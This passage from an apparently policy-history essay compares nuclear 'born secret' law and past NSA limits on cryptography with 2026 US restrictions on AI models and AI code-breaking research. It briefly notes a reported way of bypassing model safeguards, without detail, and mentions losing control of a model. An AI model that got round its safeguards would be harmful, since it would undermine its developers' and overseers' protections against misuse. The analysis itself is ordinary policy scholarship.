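But under the Act, Restricted Data can exist without anyone committing a crime. A person commits an offense by communicating, receiving or tampering with it, with intent to injure the United States or with "reason to believe" that someone will use it to do so. Those words are hard to apply to a model for two reasons.

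The first question is who communicates the information. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on its own computers and sends out answers. If an answer contained a weapon design, the developer would be in roughly the position of a publisher, although a publisher normally knows what it is printing. Zhang and Henderson suggest that a closed model might not itself be secret, because the developer can filter its answers. At least one company has since built such a filter for nuclear questions with the government's help.

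The developer of an open model communicates only when it publishes the weights, because users then run the model on their own computers. So the government would have to show that the weights themselves were Restricted Data. Zhang and Henderson think the weights could be, if they encode nuclear information that the public can retrieve, in which case they would be secret from the moment of encoding. They allow that perhaps only the weights responsible for that information would count. But nobody can reliably identify those weights among the many billions in a large model, so a court would probably have to treat the whole file as secret or none of it.

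The argument is strongest for a model that has memorized a secret document, since its weights would hold a recoverable copy. It is much weaker for a model that has memorized nothing secret but can work out a design from ordinary physics. Such a model resembles Phillips before he wrote his paper. The Act may have covered the paper, but nobody claimed that it covered the physics he had learned. Zhang and Henderson expect the risk of crossing the legal line to grow as models approach the ability of an undergraduate physicist, a level that current models have passed. If ability alone were enough, the government would have to treat most strong models as nuclear secrets, including many that people have already downloaded. Zhang and Henderson leave open whether it would be enough for AI systems that do research on their own.

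The second difficulty is the "reason to believe" requirement. On Zhang and Henderson's reading, Warren did not look closely at what the magazine's editors had thought. Once he was satisfied that the information could injure the country, he assumed they had reason to believe it could. A court that followed him might assume the same of an AI company, especially one that had warned of the danger. Zhang and Henderson quote Anthropic, which wrote in October 2024 that it was substantially closer to the nuclear, chemical and biological risks it had predicted a year before.

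That evidence is weaker than what Warren had. Energy Department officials had telephoned and visited *The Progressive* to say that this particular article contained secret data, whereas a general forecast about future models identifies no data. Warren was also deciding whether to stop a publication, and a criminal court would want stronger proof of what the defendant knew. So Zhang and Henderson go too far when they say there is a "high chance" of liability for an output synthesized from public sources. Their reading could also discourage careful testing, because a company that tests its models carefully for nuclear knowledge would be creating evidence against itself, while a careless one would not.

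Zhang and Henderson note that the Act also gives the government a milder tool, a subpoena that the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could use to examine a suspect model's outputs. They want the government to publish thresholds and guidance, because private conversations with officials may work for a few large laboratories but not for smaller developers. They add that the Act may override state laws on the same subject, such as the nuclear provisions of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. They doubt that restricting information is the right approach if an ordinary person's AI model can reconstruct what Morland and Phillips did, and suggest that governments might do better to intervene at later steps.

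### A law to classify AI research

Zhang and Henderson examine how far an existing law reaches, while Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider what a new one could do. Alex Mark works at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and Aaron Scher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, two organizations concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. They examine two policies. The first would require developers to get government approval before training or releasing powerful models. The second would let agencies classify AI research, including work done outside government, and researchers could publish it only after the government declassified it.

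Like the Atomic Energy Act, the second policy would cover private research. As outlined, it would not make that research secret automatically, since an agency would have to decide which kinds to classify. Mark and Scher compare computer chips to fissile material and advances in algorithms to nuclear science. As evidence that the nuclear system worked, they note that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 and that there is no well-publicized case of a non-state group possessing one. They say this success may be indirect. An obvious alternative explanation is that plutonium and enriched uranium are difficult to produce, and they themselves say that atomic weapons required infrastructure.

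Mark and Scher acknowledge the legal obstacles. Since *Near v. Minnesota* in 1931, the Supreme Court has presumed that prior restraints are unconstitutional. Mark and Scher distinguish two kinds. A classic prior restraint forbids publication outright, and the government has to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. An administrative one requires people to get a license first, and courts may accept it with enough procedural safeguards. They think that requiring approval for model releases would be an administrative restraint, while classifying research would be a classic one and therefore harder to justify.

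Warren found that the hydrogen bomb article met that test, but the government would have more trouble meeting it with a training algorithm. Before publishing the algorithm hurt anyone, a reader would need to obtain the chips and data, train a model, and then misuse it or lose control of it. The government's case would depend on this chain of later events, and it could be asking a court to accept a theory about AI that specialists dispute.

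The best-known case on software and prior restraint is that of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as an academic project. He wanted to publish a paper on it together with the code, but the government treated encryption software as a munition, so he needed an export license. Bernstein sued, saying that he was not free to teach the method, present it at conferences or publish it in journals. In 1996 a federal district court ruled that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, was speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court also ruled for him, holding that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint.

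Mark and Scher use the case to distinguish between parts of an AI system. The Ninth Circuit panel did not extend its protection to object code, the version of a program that instructs a machine. Model weights seem to them more like object code, since people don't discuss trillions of numbers one by one. Training algorithms are closer to Snuffle's source code, because engineers write them, read them and argue about them. If this is right, the First Amendment gives weights, which companies most fear having stolen, less protection than training algorithms, which a classification law would be meant to hide.

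*Bernstein* protects researchers less than this suggests. The full appeals court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion, the government relaxed its rules, and the Supreme Court never took up the question. Two other appeals courts have since accepted that code can be expressive, but also weighed what the code does. Mark and Scher expect university research to get the strongest protection, while courts may treat company research as a less protected kind of speech. Most frontier AI research happens in companies, so a classification law might be easiest to defend there.

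Even a valid law would be awkward to enforce. Taking a leak to trial risks revealing more of the secret, so officials usually handle leaks through internal discipline. Mark and Scher cite Ben-Ami Kadish, an American arrested in 2008 for passing about 150 documents to an Israeli agent. Some of the documents contained Restricted Data on nuclear weapons, but prosecutors did not charge him under the Atomic Energy Act.

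Finally, Congress would have to pass a law. Under the major questions doctrine, courts look for clear authorization from Congress before they let an agency decide a matter of great economic or political importance, and no existing statute clearly gives an agency power over AI research in general. This lack of clear authority would hurt the government in a free speech case, since Warren had relied on a statute that authorized his injunction. Mark and Scher also worry that agencies make rules too slowly for AI, and that a research method might become standard practice before an agency decided whether to classify it.

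### Andreessen's claim about mathematics

In December 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen claimed on Bari Weiss's podcast *Honestly* that Biden administration officials had threatened to classify the mathematics behind AI. By his account, they said that the government had taken whole areas of physics out of open research during the Cold War and could do so again.

Andreessen's account is weak evidence of what the officials said, because he was recalling a private conversation after an election in which he had supported Biden's opponent. The historical claim is at best half right, because the Atomic Energy Commission kept some physics secret but began to release whole subjects, including mathematics, as early as 1948. Officials would have needed a new statute to carry out the threat, because the equations for training a language model fall outside Restricted Data. The Biden administration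 made no public attempt to classify those equations before leaving office.

### What the government did in 2026

The Trump administration restricted AI models in 2026 without asking Congress for such a law. Its executive order of 2 June created a voluntary review. Under it, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have cyber capabilities strong enough to make them "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the government helps choose.

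The order left the threshold to be set later. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that major developers could decline to take part, and that the government would gather sensitive details about models in systems that attackers might target. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that officials finished the testing framework in August but did not publish it. In September a coalition from the left and the right asked for its release. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Many smaller companies therefore could not check whether the rules applied to them, even though the companies best placed to comply had seen the rules.

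On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign national, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees, could access two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check its customers' nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. It said the government had given it no specific details of the concern, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disables most advanced AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Anthropic understood the concern to be a way of bypassing the models' safeguards, and it called the weaknesses minor and common to other companies' models.

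Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds: a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The law firm, which advises companies on export rules, considered both uses new. The department had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using software remotely was not an export. A bill to give the department power over remote access was still before Congress, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power.

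The government did not publish the letter. Commerce often sends chip companies private letters of this type about particular foreign buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the license requirement for Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models.

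OpenAI accepted a limit without receiving such an order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the administration asked the company to restrict the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, because of what a source called "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI was dealing with the department that had shut down a competitor's models two weeks earlier, so it is hard to call its agreement purely voluntary.

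In December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased models, that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several", and that the arrangement resembled a secret regulatory regime. The article does not name the models or say who described the arrangement, and outsiders cannot check decisions about models they don't know exist. The NSA denies slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*), but it was responding to reports about a separate request that companies pause code-breaking research.

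The two measures that the government has acknowledged differ from Restricted Data in several ways:

| | Restricted Data | June testing framework | Letter to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Information on weapons, nuclear material and nuclear energy | Models above a classified cyber threshold | Two named models |
| When it starts | When the information comes into existence | When a developer agrees to a review | When Commerce sent the letter, after customers were already using the models |
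| Whom it shuts out | Everyone without clearance and need-to-know | Nobody, by the terms of the order | Foreign nationals, wherever they live |
| Whether the public can read the rule | Yes, in the Act | Only the order; the threshold and the framework are secret | No |
| How it ends | Officials declassify the information | The developer releases the model | Commerce withdrew the controls after 18 days |

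The government's actions most resembled "born secret" in that officials claimed power over something a private company had made with its own money. The letter to Anthropic cut some employees off from models they may have helped build, much as the doctrine would forbid a private inventor to discuss her own idea. But the government acted on two specific products. Neither the order nor the letter made a training method secret, and Anthropic's American staff could still use the models and, as far as these rules went, publish how they worked.

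The two cases also differed in what was secret. The Atomic Energy Act's definition of secret information is public, although a cleared reviewer may have to apply it. In 2026 anyone could use a commercial AI model, but the public could not learn what would cause the government to restrict it. A developer without access to that threshold is somewhat like Morland, who could not consult the guide.

If the report about unreleased models is accurate, that practice comes closest to the nuclear doctrine in its timing, because officials would be acting before the public knew a model existed. They would still be deciding about one model at a time, whereas Restricted Data is classified without any decision. The America First Policy Institute has proposed a rule that would come closer to the doctrine. Companies would have to tell the government about any system whose capabilities matched or exceeded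 the classified standard, whatever its stage of development. That duty would begin almost as soon as the capability existed, but it would not by itself forbid companies from telling anyone else.

No court has ruled on the 2026 measures. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government, arguing that the letter exceeded its powers under the export laws. Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. As in 1979, the restriction ended before a court decided whether the government had the power to impose it.

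## The NSA and cryptography research, 1977–1982 and 2026

The government's measures of June 2026 applied to finished AI models. That autumn, according to several news reports, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the US government's own, asked AI companies to stop a line of research. The agency had tried to restrain civilian researchers once before, in the late 1970s, when universities began to publish mathematics that it had until then studied mostly in secret.

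### The 1977 letter

According to Signal, which makes an encrypted messaging app, the government had long asserted an effective monopoly on encryption, which held back academic research in the field. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published a way for two people to communicate secretly without first sharing a key. A year later three researchers at MIT devised RSA, a practical system of this kind that much of the internet came to depend on.

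In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, a member of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, warned the institute that its cryptography conferences and publications might break the law. Export rules treated encryption equipment as a munition and covered technical data about it. On Meyer's reading, a researcher who published a paper or spoke to foreigners might be exporting arms without a license. Two journalists at *Science*, Deborah Shapley and Gina Kolata, found that Meyer worked for the NSA. The agency said he had written on his own initiative.

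Whether or not the agency was behind the letter, it led the MIT group to hold back copies of its paper, which the group had offered to mail to anyone who asked, for months while lawyers considered the risk. Hellman wrote to Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, conceding that secret cryptography had greatly helped the Allies in the Second World War but arguing that businesses now needed open research. Schwartz thought publication was lawful and that the university could defend Hellman, but he was less sure it could protect students. So at a conference that October, Hellman presented the work of two graduate students, Ralph Merkle and Stephen Pohlig, while they stood beside him. The government prosecuted no one, and the RSA paper appeared in a journal in February 1978.

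### Secrecy orders on private inventions

The NSA had a stronger legal tool against inventors who wanted patents. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, a defense agency can have the Patent Office order an applicant not to disclose an invention, even a privately funded one. In 1978, at the NSA's request, the Patent Office issued such orders to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had designed a device for encrypting data, and to Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle, who had designed a voice scrambler for inexpensive radios. Davida and Nicolai went to the press, Davida's university protested, and the government withdrew the orders within months.

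Most inventors who received secrecy orders got no such attention. In its 1980 report, the House Committee on Government Operations found that defense agencies had requested more than 41,000 orders through their joint patent board in 40 years, and that no court had ever reviewed whether one was appropriate. The only test was an agency head's opinion that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", and defense agencies had delegated that judgment to lower-ranking officials. Nobody outside the agency could overrule it, and the Patent Office could not lift an order until the agency told it to. Inventors had a right to compensation, but the Defense Department had received only 29 claims since 1945, about one for every thousand orders.

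Secrecy orders could also stay in force after the reason for them had gone. The committee described radar-absorbing tiles that the Air Force declassified in September 1970, although the secrecy order on the patent application lasted until February 1975. The orders on Davida's and Nicolai's inventions were lifted much faster, probably because their cases were public.

An inventor outside the defense world could publish an idea without patent protection, or apply for a patent and risk a secrecy order. The Act therefore gave the NSA little power over academics, who were rewarded for publishing. If anything, the two cases gave them a reason to publish first.

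### Inman's appeal and the voluntary review

Admiral Bobby Inman, who became the NSA's director in 1977, broke with the agency's habit of public silence. In interviews and a 1979 speech, he argued that open research could damage the government's ability to read foreign messages and protect its own. In 1978 he said he would like the NSA to have the kind of authority over cryptography that the Energy Department had over atomic research. That would have extended the approach behind Restricted Data to a branch of mathematics, but Congress never passed a law to do so.

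Inman also sought an agreement with universities. In 1980 the American Council on Education, which represents them, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, with members from mathematical, computing and engineering societies as well as the NSA's general counsel. In February 1981 the group recommended a trial of voluntary prepublication review. Authors would send the NSA their manuscripts, and the agency could ask for changes or ask them not to publish, giving its reasons as far as secrecy allowed. If an author objected, a committee of five would review the paper and advise both sides. The NSA's director would appoint two members, and the president's science adviser would appoint the other three from names supplied by the president of the National Academy of Sciences. The author could still publish regardless of the committee's advice.

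Davida was the only member of the group to dissent. He thought the restraints would weaken research that civilians needed to protect their own data.

Like Gregory Breit's screening of fission papers in 1940, the NSA's review scheme had no legal force. But Breit's reviewers were the authors' colleagues, while the NSA's worked for the organization that wanted the secrecy. Cryptographers in 1981 also had no war to give them a reason to comply, and no single journal dominated their field. They could publish in mathematics, computing or engineering journals in several countries.

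In January 1982 Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, called for much broader review. He told the American Association for the Advancement of Science that scientists in fields including computer software, lasers and crop forecasting should accept review before starting research and again before publishing it, and warned that they would otherwise face stricter laws. Later that year a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that openness served the country's security better than broad controls on university research.

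Some cryptographers sent the NSA their papers, and the agency objected to few of them. This is weak evidence that the review kept anything secret, or that there was little worth keeping secret, because authors who expected an objection could skip the review without penalty.

The scheme gradually lost importance as the field grew. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox, where Merkle now worked, not to publish his paper on new ciphers. A copy that had gone to an outside reviewer reached the activist John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

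### Clipper and the export fights

In the 1990s the dispute moved from papers to products. Strong encryption software still counted as a munition, and the federal government investigated Phil Zimmermann, whose free email encryption program had spread abroad, for about three years before dropping the case in 1996. Daniel Bernstein also sued over his encryption code during this period. By 2000 the government had relaxed most of the export rules.

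The government also tried to shape the encryption products people could buy. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) recounts the Clinton administration's 1993 proposal for the Clipper Chip, which would have encrypted communications while government agencies held keys to decrypt them with authorization. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in the design, and the administration eventually abandoned it. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden exposed the NSA's secret efforts to weaken encryption, which included influencing a federal standard for generating keys. NIST, the standards agency, withdrew the algorithm.

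These events matter for 2026 because a voluntary arrangement depends on trust in the reviewer. Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that much of the cryptography community regards the NSA as a malicious actor, but that the agency has been the most useful source of technical information about the recent discoveries.

### Private reports and pauses, summer to November 2026

Reporters have reconstructed the events of 2026 mainly from anonymous sources. According to VandeHei, the companies and the administration had been talking privately since summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing office, that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing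 power.

The administration asked the companies to pause their cryptography research. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. According to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story, Anthropic's research had been on hold since October and Google's had practically stopped in November. OpenAI had paused too. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a New York Times account in which the NSA also wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with it.

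The public learned of this piecemeal. According to *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026), The Information first reported that OpenAI had kept its AI away from code-breaking mathematics, the New York Times then linked pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic to the NSA, and Reuters added Google to the list on 6 December.

VandeHei could not establish whether every company complied, and on 8 December Barrett reported that the NSA was disputing reports of the request. Several news organizations have separately described the request, though they may share some sources. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also defended the government's right to control this research, which he would be unlikely to volunteer if the government had asked for nothing.

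### Anthropic's lattice papers

On 30 November, with its code-breaking research reportedly on hold, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind several NIST standards meant to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. One paper presents a new attack that would itself need a quantum computer, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. Anthropic also released computer-checked proofs, so readers did not have to take the company's word for them.

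*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic showed its results to the government and to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside cryptographers, before publishing. In its initial assessment, the panel found that the attack does not break the US post-quantum standards, but it expected the attack to improve. It advised organizations to continue moving to those standards. Anthropic said the results had no practical consequences for today's systems but "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices".

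This was close to what the study group had proposed in 1981. The researchers finished the work, the government and independent experts saw it, and the company published it. The case was easy because no system in use was in danger. On the day of publication, Blaze (2026), who had found the flaw in the Clipper Chip, defended Anthropic's attempt to make disruptive discoveries, though he criticized much else about the company. He wrote that cryptography improves because people or machines find weaknesses, and that "we can't declare a moratorium on breaking ciphers."

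### The warning and the joint statement

Two days later the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies did not see "an immediate and widespread threat". In a separate notice that day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Both could be true if the danger lies mainly in the future. The NSA said that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later, so a message sent today could be at risk even if nobody can read it yet.

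Paoletto (2026) reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight large technology companies supported the call to switch to post-quantum encryption. She quotes Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher, who was surprised by the warning and called it "quite rare".

At first it was unclear whether the agencies meant Anthropic's lattice papers. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said the agencies did not. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed, but did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies said they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They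 had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They also said they would move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

The companies and the government disclosed that a weakness exists and what to do about it, but withheld the affected algorithms and the method of attack. The advice to switch is the most useful part for someone who runs a website, and it helps an attacker less than the method would. But a rival still learns that looking for the weakness is worthwhile. The rules for the Smyth Report had taken the same problem into account after Hiroshima.

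The NSA's guidance also offered a clue to the hidden discovery. It told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, without saying that anyone had weakened them. Soghoian describes how the maintainer of a widely used cryptographic library used that list to form a theory about the discovery, but warns that such theories may be wrong. The lawsuit over Howard Morland's article had invited the same kind of guess.

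Soghoian also worries about the harm done by saying so little. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply after the warning. He expects a rushed change of encryption to cost more than a planned one and take some important systems offline. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, named no affected algorithms in its statement of 3 December. As Soghoian understands it, the outside experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy, and if they talk, they risk losing access to the most important event in their field during their careers. Under those terms, they can advise the government but cannot publicly correct false rumors.

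### The rules under consideration

Reuters' sources described three proposals that the NSA had already shared with companies:

- People in the AI industry would need government clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- The NSA would get a first look at significant findings from AI code-breaking.
- Companies would limit commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

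The companies already do much of what the last two would require. They reported the autumn's findings to the government before the public heard of them, and they said in the joint statement that they were strengthening safeguards to keep their commercial and internal models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. A formal rule would mainly make these practices harder to abandon and extend them to companies that have not volunteered.

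Requiring clearances would be a bigger change, because the government would also choose who may do the research, which it never did under the 1981 scheme. The government often requires clearances for private employees on sensitive government work, but Reuters notes that it has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science.

One of Reuters' sources said that some non-American cryptographers could lose access to their own work if it were classified. AI companies employ foreign experts all over the world, so they would have to seek exemptions or reserve important research for Americans. Anthropic's foreign staff had already lost access to two of its models for a time in June. A similar case arose in cryptography in 1987, when the Army obtained a secrecy order on a patent application by Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, and colleagues at an Israeli institute. They were not Americans,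 had done the work in Israel and had already presented it at conferences. The government soon withdrew the order.

The legal basis for the rules is also unclear. Reuters could not determine whether the NSA intended formal requirements, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply. Restricted Data does not include cryptography, and the Invention Secrecy Act applies only when somebody seeks a patent. Ordinary classification also fits poorly. President Carter's 1978 order, which the House committee quoted, barred officials from classifying private research that used no classified information unless the government acquired a proprietary interest in it. President Obama's 2009 order likewise limited classification to information that the government owns, produces or controls.

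The remaining obvious route is export controls, which the Commerce Department has traditionally run. Its June letter to Anthropic stretched those powers, and no court has tested that use. A company that challenged a limit on publishing could also argue, as Bernstein did, that the government was restraining speech. A company might instead accept the rules by contract, which would avoid most of these problems but also mean that no judge would rule on them.

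### Who should control the mathematics

Altman thinks the decision belongs to the government. On a podcast broadcast on 6 December, he called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and encryption "a little bit of special case", because the government's interest in it is so strong. He said the government was right to decide that it should settle how such work happens and "who sees what when". His view is somewhat more credible because the restriction applies to his own company. But OpenAI also needs good relations with officials who can delay its models, and a rule that binds its main American rivals equally harms it less than pausing alone would.

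Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign AI companies could freely do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. Castro, who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues that limiting the search for weaknesses would leave the government and the public more exposed. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that industry heavyweights and independent experts also expect controls to harm national security. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

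Soghoian's argument is about independent discovery, while the officials VandeHei describes were worried about theft. If China's best chance of getting the results is to steal them, a pause helps by leaving less to steal. Restricting access to existing findings would also help, with fewer drawbacks. If Chinese laboratories are likely to find the weaknesses themselves, a pause mostly delays the defenders. Reuters' sources say that the pause has already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only about 90 days behind American ones.

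Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately within a few months, which is some evidence that others could repeat the discoveries. But they haven't said whether they found the same weaknesses, and both had some of the strongest models in the world. Their experience suggests that a laboratory with a comparable model could repeat the discoveries, but it is much weaker evidence about a laboratory with a weaker model or far less computing power.

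The argument also lacks a distinction between keeping an attack method secret and stopping the search for further attacks. Secrecy can protect organizations while they replace the affected encryption, since they can switch without knowing how the attack works. Stopping the search is harder to justify as protection, because defenders don't learn which other systems they need to replace. Goldwasser and Blaze were objecting to limits on the search, so Anthropic and OpenAI can consistently cite Goldwasser while refusing to publish their own methods.

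### The two episodes compared

| | 1977–1982 | 2026, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | Inman, in public, after Meyer's letter and the secrecy orders | The NSA, in private |
| What the agency wanted | To see finished papers before publication | A pause in research, then control over who does it and a first look at findings |
| Who could refuse | Any author who was not seeking a patent | Three companies that depend on the government's goodwill |
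| Who reviewed | NSA staff, with an advisory committee for disputes | The NSA; for the lattice papers, also an outside panel |
| What a rival needed | Mathematical training | A very strong AI model and, probably, a great deal of computing power |

The 1981 scheme was more voluntary than the 2026 pauses, because a professor who ignored it lost nothing. In 2026 the agency requesting the pauses also helped decide which models needed government testing, and it reportedly slowed some unreleased ones. A company could refuse to pause its cryptography research, but it would have to consider how refusing might affect its next product.

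Asking three companies to pause is also easier than asking a whole academic field. In 1977 a graduate student or a foreign mathematician could work on new ciphers with little equipment, and IBM and the British government had already reached some of the same results in secret. In 2026 the work reportedly depends on models that only a few companies have. This makes a pause practical for now, much as control of uranium and plutonium made nuclear secrecy more effective, but only until another laboratory, at home or abroad, builds a good enough model.

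The NSA's interest has also changed. In the 1970s it feared that civilians would create codes it could not break, which put it at odds with people who wanted better protection. In 2026 it urged everyone to adopt stronger encryption, and secrecy about the attack may protect them while they do. But an agency that breaks codes can also exploit a weakness that others don't know about. Soghoian asks whether the NSA knew of these weaknesses before the companies found them, a question that only people with access to classified information can answer. If the agency saw every new finding first, it would have the earliest chance to warn the public, and also to exploit the flaw.

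## Staff, partnerships and analogies between weapons labs and AI companies

One rule the NSA proposed in 2026 would require government clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson found that getting a clearance at a weapons laboratory, and then living by its rules, helped turn newly hired physicists into weapons scientists. People who had gone through this could have taken its habits to AI companies. The companies could also have picked up some of those habits from working with the laboratories or from books about the Manhattan Project.

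### How Livermore made weapons scientists

Gusterson began as a nuclear peace activist. At a high school debate he faced a scientist from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which has designed nuclear weapons since 1952, and was impressed. Three years later, in 1987, he moved to Livermore to start fieldwork, according to MIT News. His book *Nuclear Rites* appeared in 1996. He told Dreifus (2002), in *Finding Rich Fodder in Nuclear Scientists*, that he has also studied scientists at Los Alamos.

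Recruits joined a weapons laboratory before they were allowed to know about much of its work. Debra Rosenthal interviewed scientists at Los Alamos and Sandia, the third American weapons laboratory, for *At the Heart of the Bomb* (1990). She found that all regular staff needed a "Q" clearance, which usually came within six months of hiring. Until then, much of the workplace was closed to them. A historian who joined Los Alamos in 1994 could not visit the project supervisor's office until cleared.

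*Nuclear Rites* (Yee, 1998), a book review, describes the security clearance as a rite of passage, the anthropologist's term for a ceremony that moves a person from one status to another. The clearance was partly an honor. According to MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997), the security checks reminded scientists that they belonged to a select community and added to their pride in their skill and patriotism.

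Cleared staff had to follow daily security rules and needed special permission for top-secret material. *Working with Secrets*, a set of excerpts chosen by the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organization, includes Rosenthal's list of offenses that surprised newcomers, such as closing a safe with the dial left on the last number of the combination or keeping a radio with a tape recorder in the office. At Sandia, three infractions could end a career, and one scientist there complained of having to carry a bundle of papers to the bathroom.

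Livermore scientists could not discuss their work with their spouses, and one wife learned what her husband's project was only when she sat in on his interview with Gusterson. Scientists also policed themselves, for instance by staying away from peace activists' meetings. Gusterson wrote that the laboratory's surveillance could "become internalized", and that secrecy made the scientists loyal to one another and somewhat isolated from everyone else. He also found that the laboratory applied its rules unevenly and that scientists interpreted them differently, so recruits learned an attitude more than a set of rules.

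The isolation hurt weapons scientists professionally. Some academics refused to send drafts of their papers to people doing classified research. A young Los Alamos weapons designer told Rosenthal that people there could do very bad technical work without anyone knowing, as Merton would have predicted for science without outside critics. Scientists also could not list classified projects on a public resume, so the longer they stayed in weapons work, the harder they found it to leave.

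These passages come from a critic of the laboratories, and the Study Group had no reason to pick contented scientists. But the MIT reviewer pointed out that several other books on weapons plants, including the reviewer's own, had described a similarly isolated world, so the pattern was probably not peculiar to Livermore.

An ethnography can record things that no archive holds, such as what a scientist's wife knew about his work. Secrecy kept Gusterson from watching people work, so he relied on interviews, but he printed fourteen pages of comments by nine of his subjects, which gave them a chance to object. His method cannot separate the effect of the laboratory from the effect of who chose to join it, since people who disliked secrecy may have gone elsewhere. He also studied people who were still part of the laboratory community, so the book offers little evidence on whether a scientist who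 left would behave the same way ten years later at a company with no security fence. A Livermore veteran could persuade an AI company to copy a rule but could not give new colleagues a security clearance, and much of what Gusterson described depended on the government's power to investigate and punish people.

### Who moved to AI companies

Nobody appears to have published a systematic count of moves between the weapons laboratories or security agencies and AI companies. The record consists of individual appointments, mostly ones that a company wanted the public to know about:

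| Role | Person | Earlier position | AI company | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Paul Nakasone | Director of the NSA | OpenAI | 2024 |
| Policy | Sasha Baker | Acting under secretary of defense for policy | OpenAI | 2024 |
| Policy | Katrina Mulligan | Chief of staff to the secretary of the Army | OpenAI | 2024 |
| Policy | Tarun Chhabra | Technology coordinator at the National Security Council | Anthropic | 2025 |
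| Outside adviser | Jill Hruby | Director of Sandia, then head of the National Nuclear Security Administration | Anthropic | 2025 |
| Outside adviser | Lisa Gordon-Hagerty | Head of the National Nuclear Security Administration | Anthropic | 2025 |
| Security chief | Jason Clinton | Google | Anthropic | 2023 |
| Security chief | Dane Stuckey | Palantir | OpenAI | 2024 |

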